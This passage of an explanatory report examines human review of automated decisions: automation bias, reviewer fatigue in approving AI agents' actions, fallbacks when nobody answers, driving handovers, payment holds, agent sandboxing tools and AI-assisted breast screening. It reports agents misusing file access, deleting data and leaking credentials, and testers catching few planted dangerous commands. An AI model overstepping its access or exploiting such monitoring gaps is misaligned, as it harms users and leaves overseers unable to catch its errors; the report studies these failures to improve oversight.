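| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

These figures set limits on the catch and wrongful-overturn rates. The AI misclassified about 27 of every 100 birds, and people and the AI together got about 17 more right than the AI alone. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, a catch rate of at least 63%. On hotel reviews, they must have wrongly overturned at least 4 of the AI's 73 correct answers per 100, even if they caught none of its errors. If they caught a third of its errors, they wrongly overturned 13 correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging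 when to trust the AI.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. From 1,955 results in 420 papers, they found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. The researchers made only small checks of the agents' work, and the results vary widely between experiments.

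These averages are evidence against having a person review every case, but weaker evidence against escalation, where a person decides only selected cases. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The Google DeepMind raters were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the cases selected for them.

### The wrong answer in Austin

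The remote agent who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin had good conditions for answering correctly. The NTSB reported daylight, clear weather and a dry road. Waymo's car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus, and a fourth passed before the agent replied. After the reply, Waymo's car drove on, and the car behind it followed.

This resembles a wrongful overturn, since the car was already doing the right thing, although the software sent the agent a question and not a proposal to stay put. Automation bias is an unlikely explanation because the agent had no suggested answer to accept. The wording may have contributed, though the preliminary findings give no reason for the mistake. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and "No" is the right answer if either part is false. An agent who recognised the bus but could not see the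 lights might have answered "No", when "I can't tell" would have been much safer.

Human error is only part of Waymo's problem with school buses. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the violations came after the company said it had finished installing a software fix a year earlier. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations documented by Austin's school district and six by schools in Atlanta. Those totals don't separate cases where a remote agent answered from cases where the software acted alone, so they can't show whether the agents prevented more violations than they caused.

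### Automation bias, rarity and haste

Automation bias is closely related to confirmation bias, a more general habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, *Confirmation bias*). The two reinforce each other when a reviewer sees the machine's proposal first and then looks for reasons to agree with it.

Automation bias lowers both of the reviewer's rates. If payment reviewers approve half of their cases without checking, their catch rate falls from 70% to 35% and their wrongful-overturn rate from 5% to 2.5%. The service then makes about 104 wrong decisions an hour instead of 87, which halves the benefit of review. Automation bias alone cannot raise the total above 120, the number of wrong decisions without review. The worst results come from reviewers who intervene often and badly. At a catch rate of 30% and a wrongful-overturn rate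 of 20%, the total would be 138.

Rare errors are also easier to miss than common ones, even for someone looking for them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for particular objects in cluttered images. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

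Those figures don't transfer directly to payment review, which isn't a visual search, but rarity may help explain the difference between the studies of agents. Yan's participants saw 18 actions, 7 of them overreaching, while Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a session that could include dozens of prompts. The tasks, people and wording of the prompts also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rarity.

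When a service sets its own threshold, escalating more cases can make reviewers less likely to catch errors, because wrong proposals become rarer among the cases they see. Suppose the payment service hires more reviewers and escalates another 240 payments an hour, each with a 5% chance of a wrong proposal. The share of wrong proposals among escalated payments falls from 25% to 15%. At the usual rates, the extra reviews correct about 8 errors and add about 11, which raises total errors from 87 to 90. If the lower share of wrong proposals also reduced the catch rate from 70% to 65% on every escalated payment, the total would be 94.

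A visible failure can restore reviewers' attention, but perhaps only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's code had visibly failed on the previous task. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into the repair itself, and the researchers did not vary how long people had, so the difference does not show that five more minutes would have helped. In their earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, people said they checked less when rushed, and one said a busy person might not even notice doing so.

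The payment service can at least calculate how far its catch rate could fall before the added errors outweighed the savings from faster review. Cutting each review from four minutes to three saves £1 a payment, half from reviewers' time and half from reduced delay. That comes to £240 an hour. Each percentage point of the catch rate is worth £60 an hour, because reviewers see 60 wrong proposals an hour and each error costs £100. On an ordinary day, faster review therefore saves money only if the catch rate falls by less than four percentage points.

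Reviewers are more tempted to hurry when there is a backlog, because 20 of them taking three minutes a case could handle 400 payments an hour instead of 300. But they would remove more errors in total only if their catch rate stayed above about 56%. Otherwise, they would do better to review 300 payments at the slower pace and approve the rest without review, particularly if those 300 were the riskiest.

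### A model of limited oversight capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, combines these ideas in a simulation of a person who approves an AI agent's actions. An automated guard gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The reviewer begins the day perfectly reliable and stays so for the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches a minimum of 20%. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far, then

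reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th review, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, such as editing files and deploying code, that were deliberately hard to judge. By Turan's own labels, 83 of them were dangerous. A low escalation rate lets dangerous actions through unseen, while a high one tires the reviewer, who then approves them. The safest rate lies in between:

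| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. Almost any curve that falls steeply enough would put the safest escalation rate below 100%, so the model shows how fatigue could make more review less safe, but not how many reviews it takes before that happens. The escalation rates of 64% to 72% are also specific to a set of actions of which two-thirds are dangerous, so they are no guide for a payment service that escalates 4%.

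The simulated reviewer never rejects a safe action, so fatigue alone explains why safety peaks at an intermediate escalation rate. Wrongful overturns produce a similar peak without fatigue. The payment service's reviewers never tire, but reviewing all 6,000 payments would still leave far more errors than reviewing only the riskiest 240. A realistic model would include both fatigue and wrongful overturns, and its safest escalation rate would probably be lower than with either alone.

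Turan excludes bank fraud from the model's scope because a bank eventually learns which transactions were fraudulent, so it can check its reviewers and its software against those outcomes and use whichever predicts better. This scope seems too narrow, because fraud reviewers can get tired too, and known outcomes would let a bank measure the curve that Turan had to assume. Using one predictor for everything would also lose the benefit of sending each case to whichever is better at it.

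The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is some evidence for a declining curve, but it starts far below the perfect reliability in Turan's model. Suppose the payment reviewers' catch rate fell by the same proportion after 50 cases, from 70% to about 21%. At 12 cases an hour each, they would reach that point a little over four hours into a shift. From then on, they would correct about 12 errors an hour and add 9, and the threshold from the cost rule would rise from 12% to 35%. The average escalated payment, with a 25% chance of a wrong proposal, would no longer be worth sending to them. The decline may well be slower for payment reviewers, since they review each case carefully rather than responding to quick prompts.

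### Better information and fewer prompts

These results could be due to badly designed review, and people might do well with clearer information and fewer interruptions. The evidence that better information helps is mixed but encouraging in places. In the Google DeepMind study, search results and quoted evidence made raters considerably more accurate on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Participants in the hidden-defect study also did well once they had evidence on the screen that exposed the defect, recognising it in 30 of 35 cases. Most failures happened because participants never produced that evidence.

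It is hard to know which evidence to give the reviewer. A system that left out refunds when writing billing code may leave them out again when selecting what to show the reviewer. More general information can even make matters worse. In one of the two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In the other, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

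That second result might still be useful under escalation. If the model is wrong in only a quarter of cases, a small loss of accuracy on the cases it gets right can cancel a gain on the ones it gets wrong. A service could show both arguments only where the model is most likely to be wrong, and the gain might then outweigh the loss. The experiment didn't test this, so a service would have to test it on its own cases.

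The experiments suggest that fatigue often isn't the main problem, so showing reviewers fewer prompts may not help much. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands on average and only about 17% early in their sessions, so staying fresh throughout would have raised the average by only three or four percentage points. In Yan's study, the two designs with 10 or 11 prompts blocked no more overreaching actions than the one with 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, though, so that result is weak evidence about a full day's work.

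Removing prompts is more promising when it also makes errors more common among those that remain. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and an automated check catches 83% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. It flags 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. A person who reviews only the flagged actions sees fewer than 500 prompts instead of 100,000, and about one in six is dangerous instead of one in 1,000. The reviewer has more time for each decision and a much better reason to look closely. The other 17 dangerous actions still go through unreviewed.

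Mitchell and colleagues return to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. They recommend rotating reviewers, adding deliberate friction before important decisions, training people to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. These recommendations draw on older research into automation, and their effect on the catch rate for AI agents is still largely unknown.

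The payment service could use reviewers' idle time for practice cases with known answers. At 80% utilisation, each of its 20 reviewers has about 12 idle minutes an hour, enough for three cases. Practice would raise skill only if reviewers learned promptly what they had missed. In the hidden-defect study, participants saw how their solutions had done after the first three tasks, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often in the second round, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. Every participant received the feedback, so practice with the tasks may account for some of the improvement.

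## What the system does while it waits for an answer

So far, the payment service has held every escalated payment until a reviewer decides. The hold lasts a few minutes on an ordinary day, but after an hour of doubled escalations the wait alone reaches 36 minutes, and with nobody on shift the hold could last all night. Each escalation therefore needs a deadline and a fallback if no reviewer answers in time.

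The deadline has to give a person enough time to notice the case, understand it and reply. It also has to come early enough for the reply to make a difference, and for some decisions no deadline meets both conditions.

### Four ways to handle the wait

The simplest choice is to hold the case, so that nothing takes effect until a person answers. This works only if the system can pause the case without side effects and someone will eventually review it. For example, a request to delete old records can be held because keeping them another week does no harm. Holding fails when the delay causes harm, such as making a tenant's rent late, or when everyone assumes that someone else is handling the case.

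The system can instead take a safe default, which is the decision with the lowest expected cost without a reviewer. Someone has to work out those costs beforehand, and the best default can differ between cases. In the earlier example, releasing a fraudulent payment costs £500 and blocking a genuine one costs £20, so the service should block a payment at the deadline if its probability of fraud is above 3.8% and release it otherwise.

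Systems commonly stop by default while they wait, but this is safe only if they stop in a safe state. A car that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance, as one of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco did. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies incomplete.

A third choice is to proceed at once and review afterwards. This works only if decisions can be reversed and the wrong ones can be found. It avoids delay, but the review may come too late to repair the damage. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which covers British scams in which victims are tricked into sending money themselves, reports that the firms that sent the payments recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, by which time the money has usually been moved elsewhere.

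Finally, the system can announce what it intends to do and proceed unless a person objects in time. The notice must reach someone able to judge the case and leave that person enough time to act. This approach fails when nobody reads the notice, because the system treats an unread notice as consent.

### When silence counts as approval

Suppose the payment service applies its own proposed decision to any payment that no reviewer has opened within six minutes. On an ordinary day, hardly any payments wait that long. During the hour of doubled escalations, 480 payments arrive, but reviewers can handle only 300. After ten minutes, 30 payments are waiting, so the next one will wait six minutes. From then on, payments reach the deadline at a rate of 180 an hour, so about 150 are decided without review by the end of the surge.

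The deadline helps by limiting the queue to 30 payments instead of 180. But each of the 150 payments that reach the deadline waits six minutes, at a cost of £3, for a review that never happens. The deadline also takes no account of risk, so a payment with a 60% risk of error is as likely to go unreviewed as one with a 13% risk. Raising the escalation threshold during the surge would leave a similar number of payments unreviewed, but they would be the least risky ones and would go through immediately.

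An automatic "yes" also lets fraudsters who learn of the six-minute rule submit many suspicious payments together and wait for reviewers to fall behind. An automatic "no" prevents this, but genuine customers then wait six minutes and are refused without anyone reviewing their payments.

Approval by silence is reasonable when a mistake is easy to reverse and the people who would object have a reason to pay attention. For example, an agent might tell a team on Monday that it will archive a shared folder on Friday unless someone objects. For more serious actions, the system should at least record whether anyone opened the notice, so that people reading the log can tell whether someone chose not to object or never saw the notice.

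### Choosing by reversibility and speed

The best choice depends mainly on whether someone can undo the action and how quickly harm grows while the decision is outstanding.

| | Harm grows over days | Harm grows over minutes | Harm grows within seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Proceed unless someone objects: an agent reorganises the folders of a backed-up project | Proceed and review afterwards: a bank freezes a card that someone may have stolen | Proceed and review afterwards: a website moves visitors from a failing server to a spare one |
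| **Hard or impossible to undo** | Hold: an agent asks to delete a company's old records | Hold with reviewers on duty, then take the safe default: a customer sends a deposit to a new payee while the seller waits | Act within limits set beforehand: a car brakes for an obstacle |

Acting and refusing to act can differ in how easy they are to undo. A bank can usually send a wrongly blocked payment later, but it seldom recovers all the money from one it wrongly released. This favours blocking doubtful payments by default, unless the customer would lose something by paying late.

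The same action can also belong in different cells, depending on the customer's situation. Freezing a card is easy to undo for a customer at home, but much harder to undo for one who is abroad at night with no other way to pay. A service that uses one fallback for all card freezes will therefore get some of them wrong.

### How long drivers take to take back control

Irreversible harm within seconds is the hardest case, because people may be unable to answer in time. Researchers have closely measured how long people take to respond in cars that drive themselves under some conditions and hand control back when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In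 one analysis it cites, the average across 520 cases was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Individual drivers vary widely too. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examined non-urgent handovers and found that drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and less consistently. Times in the study ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds and more than 900 metres in 25.7 seconds. The study's researchers advised designing for this range as well as the average, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

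A driver's first response does not end the danger. Wang and Zhou analysed real-road recordings of cars with systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if they kept closing at the same speed. In 78.5% of these takeovers, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

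The gap was already closing and brakes need time to work, so this doesn't show that taking over made matters worse. These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and most of those who braked or steered had started before the system switched off. Someone who had been watching a film would probably need longer. The deadline for a human answer therefore has to leave time for the answer to take effect.

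Liang and colleagues estimate that margin from studies that recommended how much warning to give drivers. Drivers took about 2.65 seconds on average to respond, which left another six seconds of the recommended warning. Longer warnings help only up to a point, since drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a margin, though this still needs testing.

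### What UN Regulation 157 requires

International rules for automated lane keeping combine a request to the driver with a fallback that works without one. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to systems that drive at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between directions of traffic. Under the version in force from January 2023, a handover works as follows:

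1. When the system detects a situation it can't handle, it immediately asks the driver to take over. If it knows of the situation in advance, such as a motorway exit, it has to ask early enough that the car could stop first.
2. The system continues driving while it waits. It may slow down, but it may not stop the car unless the situation requires it.
3. It has to intensify the warning within four seconds.
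4. If the driver still hasn't responded, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than ten seconds after the first request. It switches on the hazard lights and brings the car to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

The driver can take over at any point in this sequence. If a collision is imminent, the system brakes as hard as necessary, and may swerve, without waiting for the driver. After a severe failure, it may begin the stopping manoeuvre at once.

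At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in the ten seconds of waiting. Stopping at 4 metres per second squared then takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. The software must therefore be able to drive safely by itself for about 19 seconds and half a kilometre after asking for help, or slow down earlier. A driver who needs 25.7 seconds to take over will find the car already stopped. It may be in its own lane, because the regulation requires it to reach a safer place only if it can.

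The regulation also requires the system to check that a driver is available before it needs one. The system monitors whether the driver is in the seat and belted, and looks for signs of attention such as blinking or head movements. The payment service could easily do something similar by checking whether any reviewers are logged in. If none are, it should use the fallback immediately, because waiting for the deadline would only add delay.

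### Limits set beforehand

When a decision has to take effect before a person can answer, people can control it only by deciding in advance what the system may do. Regulation 157 set the ten-second wait and the limits on braking long before any car met an obstacle. The driver's later response can improve the outcome, but the car's safety can't depend on it.

A payment at a shop till is less dangerous but has a similar problem, since a customer won't wait four minutes for a review. The service could let payments of up to £50 through without review, up to a daily total of £200 for each customer. An undetected thief could then take at most £200 a day from one account through these payments. But if the same fraud affected 1,000 customers, the loss could reach £200,000 in a day, so the service would also need a limit on total losses or on the number of unusual payments. When it reached that limit,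 it could pause the affected type of payment and call a person.

People have more time to think when they set limits in advance than when they review each case, but they have to foresee the circumstances in which the limits will apply. A reviewer can notice that a payment is odd in a way no rule mentions, while a system using a fixed limit handles it like any other payment of the same size. People therefore need to review outcomes regularly and adjust the limits, and someone has to be accountable for the limits applied to cases no person saw.

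### How long a British bank may hold a payment

For some decisions, the law fixes how long a customer may have to wait. In the United Kingdom, a payment normally has to reach the recipient's bank by the end of the business day after the bank receives the order. Since 30 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have been able to delay suspicious payments for longer. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), as amended and in force in August 2026, the firm must meet these conditions:

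- By the end of the next business day, it has established reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
- It uses the delay to contact the payer or another relevant party, such as the police, and establish whether to make the payment.
- It delays no longer than necessary, and never beyond the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order.
- It tells the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do, by the end of the next business day, unless telling the payer would be unlawful.

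For an order received on a Thursday, with no public holidays, the firm must have reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of Friday and reach a decision by the end of the following Wednesday. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates these firms, says in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that a firm without reasonable grounds by the first deadline loses the power to delay. If the review queue is long, that deadline could pass before anyone looks at the payment. The FCA also says that an unusual payment is only a reason to inquire further, so a high anomaly score would not necessarily justify a four-day hold.

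The regulations limit how long a firm can delay a payment but don't specify what it should do if it has no answer by then. Firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious at the end of the fourth day but had found no further evidence. The FCA replied that a delay doesn't change the terms on which a firm may refuse a payment. The firm still has to decide whether to pay or refuse, even if the customer hasn't responded. Refusing may not protect the customer, because someone who trusts a fraudster can try again through another bank. The FCA therefore allows firms to use the delay to persuade the customer as well as to investigate.

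A hold can seriously harm a genuine customer. The Society of Licensed Conveyancers, whose members handle property sales, warned that a four-day freeze could be catastrophic for home buyers, according to the BBC's *Banks to put four-day hold on suspicious payments*. The firm holding the payment has to cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, even if it eventually refuses the payment. This rule doesn't require it to cover wider losses, so a buyer who lost a house would probably bear most of the cost.

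At the payment service's assumed cost of £0.50 a minute, a four-day delay would cost £2,880, far more than the £100 error it might prevent. A hold that long makes sense only for large payments, or for customers who lose little by waiting. The real cost is unlikely to rise steadily. A house buyer may lose nothing for three days and then a great deal in the hour when the sale was due to complete, so the firm should ask when the customer needs the money to arrive.

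Frontier Economics found that stronger fraud controls had added friction mainly to higher-risk payments, with limited evidence of wider harm to consumers or businesses. But it was evaluating rules on reimbursing victims and publishing fraud data, so its findings are little help in estimating how many genuine payments the four-day rule has delayed. The FCA expects firms to record the grounds for each delay, its length and whether the payment went ahead, which would provide some of the data needed for an estimate.

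### Trial runs and undo for software agents

Software agents can sometimes act provisionally while they wait for an answer. An agent can save a copy of the system's state, called a snapshot, before it acts, so that a rollback can restore that state later. It can also stage its changes, keeping them apart from the real files until someone accepts them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved harm that was at least partly permanent, 29% involved harm that took considerable effort to repair, and 31% involved harm that was easy to fix. The researchers then built YoloFS, a filesystem that stages an agent's changes until the user accepts them and takes snapshots as the agent works. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side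 effects, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes were still staged, so the user could reject them.

Staging also reduces the time lost when an answer comes late. Suppose an agent has a question at 11 p.m. and its user returns at 7 a.m. If it waits, it loses eight hours of work. If it continues in a staged copy on an assumption that has a 90% chance of being right, it wastes eight hours only one time in ten, or 48 minutes on average. But the user then has eight hours of changes to review in the morning, and may miss an error that would have been obvious in a single change.

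Caper, a system from October 2026, goes further by running each command before deciding whether to allow it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, designed it because the text of a command may not reveal its effects. An instruction to clear out old build files, for example, can delete the source code in a project whose settings define "clean" differently. Caper takes these steps:

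1. It takes a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records the effects, without yet showing the output to the agent.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any access to protected data such as passwords.
4. A separate language model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
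5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try a safer approach.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool with hidden harmful code. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper, 62.7% with Claude Code's automated check and 71.6% without any approval. Giving the language model a report of each command's effects greatly reduced false alarms. On matching tasks with harmless tools, Caper blocked 1.0% of the commands, while the same model without the report blocked 61.8%.

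The added delay was small. The model took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide with the report and 3.3 seconds without it. At the 95th percentile, it took 6.4 seconds with the report and 11.4 seconds without it. The snapshot and trial run added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. At the median times, approving 30 commands would take a little under two minutes. The experiments did not include human reviewers, who would take longer. The report might still help them, since people in the hidden-defect study usually recognised a defect once the evidence was on the screen.

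Rollback restores only what is inside the isolated environment. It can't retrieve a message someone has received, and as Zhong and colleagues write, "a leaked credential cannot be unread". In Wu and colleagues' tests on a broader set of 682 tasks, agents using YoloFS caused harm in 21.2% of tasks, slightly more than the 19.7% for agents running without any approval, partly because undoing changes could not recall credentials the agents had already sent. A user checking the staged changes at the end would have prevented some of the other harm, but the tests apparently didn't include one.

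Caper avoids this problem by blocking network access during the trial, but many useful commands need the network. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a recorder that returns placeholder replies. The recording shows where data would have gone, although a command that depends on a real reply may behave differently. Malicious code could also detect the trial and wait until later to do harm.

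A system can prepare an email or a bank transfer and show it to a reviewer, but the reviewer has to decide before it is sent. An email program that offers to "undo" sending for 30 seconds keeps the message in the outbox for that time, then sends it if the user does nothing. Treating silence as approval may be good enough for catching a typing mistake, but it is a poor safeguard when an agent writes to a customer at 3 a.m.

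## Selective review in breast screening and in courts

In both breast screening programmes and criminal courts, a machine estimates risk and a person makes the final decision, and researchers have studied the results on real cases. Some screening programmes use the estimate to decide how many radiologists read an image. In court, a judge decides every case and can depart from the recommendation that accompanies the risk score.

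### One radiologist or two

European breast screening uses double reading as standard, meaning that two radiologists examine each woman's mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast). If they suspect cancer, the clinic recalls her for further tests. Radiologists decide difficult cases together in a consensus meeting. A meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* suggests that double reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for some 2,300 extra readings.

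The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could choose the images that deserve a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and the radiologists followed these rules:

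- One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9.
- Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, which were 7.2% of the total.
- For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists read the images without the marks first, then switched them on.
- For roughly the top 1%, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
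- If the software failed to produce a score, the fallback was ordinary double reading.

This is a mild form of escalation, because a radiologist saw every image and the score determined only whether a second one did.

| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
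| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts of cancers found, false alarms and readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the other results. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. An earlier interim analysis by Lång and colleagues covered the first 80,033 women. It showed 44.3% fewer readings with AI support and the same false-alarm rate in both groups, with 244 cancers found in the AI-supported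 group and 203 in the other.

The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would rise when fewer radiologists reviewed the scans. They were 12% less common in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This rules out the 20% rise the researchers had set as their limit, but it doesn't establish that interval cancers fell.

The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because finding a cancer that would never have caused harm raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one, but leads to needless treatment. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11, while radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should develop about the same number of cancers, so, chance aside, most of the extra 76 would otherwise have been found at a later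 screening or never. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Reassuringly, the number of lowest-grade cancers of the main in situ type did not increase, and most of the other 53 were small invasive cancers, for which early treatment is likely to help.

### Marks on the image and selective routing

MASAI tested several changes together. Radiologists in the AI group saw risk scores and marks as well as reading fewer images twice, and no group received only one of these changes. The interim results still give a good idea of what routing contributed:

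| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | About 210 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | About 14 |

A second radiologist would have found very little among women with low scores, so dropping that reading saved most of the work with little loss. Routing only removes readings, so it can hardly explain the extra cancers detected. Those detections probably resulted from the marks, the instruction to recall, and the score's effect on the radiologists. Lång and colleagues hoped that high scores would make radiologists more alert and low scores would make them less prone to false alarms. This makes use of the low-prevalence effect, since a radiologist who knows that one image in 14 shows cancer has more reason to keep looking.

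Other studies separate the two gains more clearly. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each image, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women without a significant change in recalls. There was no second reading to remove, so routing played no part in that gain.

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen hid the software's results until the routine double reading was complete. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software then returned 1,345 of 10,889 examinations for another look. Radiologists recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. Most of the extra looks took 30 seconds or less.

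The researchers also simulated routing by letting the software replace the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first that a recall was unnecessary. This would have removed 37% of the reading work without missing any cancer that routine screening had found. The extra cancers found in GEMINI came from the flags, which, unlike the routing, were used in real decisions.

### The German system of tags and warnings

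*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each examination independently. The AI software tagged 57% of examinations as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist was about to clear one of these, the software displayed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

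After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They recalled slightly fewer women with the software, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The safety net appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, enough to account for most of the gain in detection. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

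PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it for the examinations tagged as normal and switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The researchers discovered this during the study and changed their analysis to correct for it. Their results held up under several checks, but only random assignment could rule out this kind of bias.

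### When nobody reads the low-risk images

In PRAIM, radiologists still read every examination, including the 154,891 in the AI group that were tagged normal. They recalled 1,905 of those women and found 20 cancers. With two readings per examination, at an average of 39 seconds each, radiologists spent roughly 170 hours and raised 94 false alarms for each cancer found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else they could do with the time.

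Eisemann and colleagues simulated a system that cleared all the tagged images without a human reading. Compared with ordinary double reading, detection was still 16.7% higher and recalls were 15% lower. When people read everything, detection was 17.6% higher.

A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested a similar approach in a trial. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, and the software excluded the rest as low-risk. Detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much, whereas the German simulation had predicted fewer recalls. Different software, thresholds and clinics could explain the difference. Radiologists may also behave differently when they see only the examinations the software hasn't excluded, and a simulation based on their past decisions can't include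 that change.

Higher detection also doesn't show that the unread images were free of cancer. A cancer in an unread image goes undetected until the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. Interval cancers therefore matter even more for judging this design than they did in MASAI.

### Fewer readings and faster results

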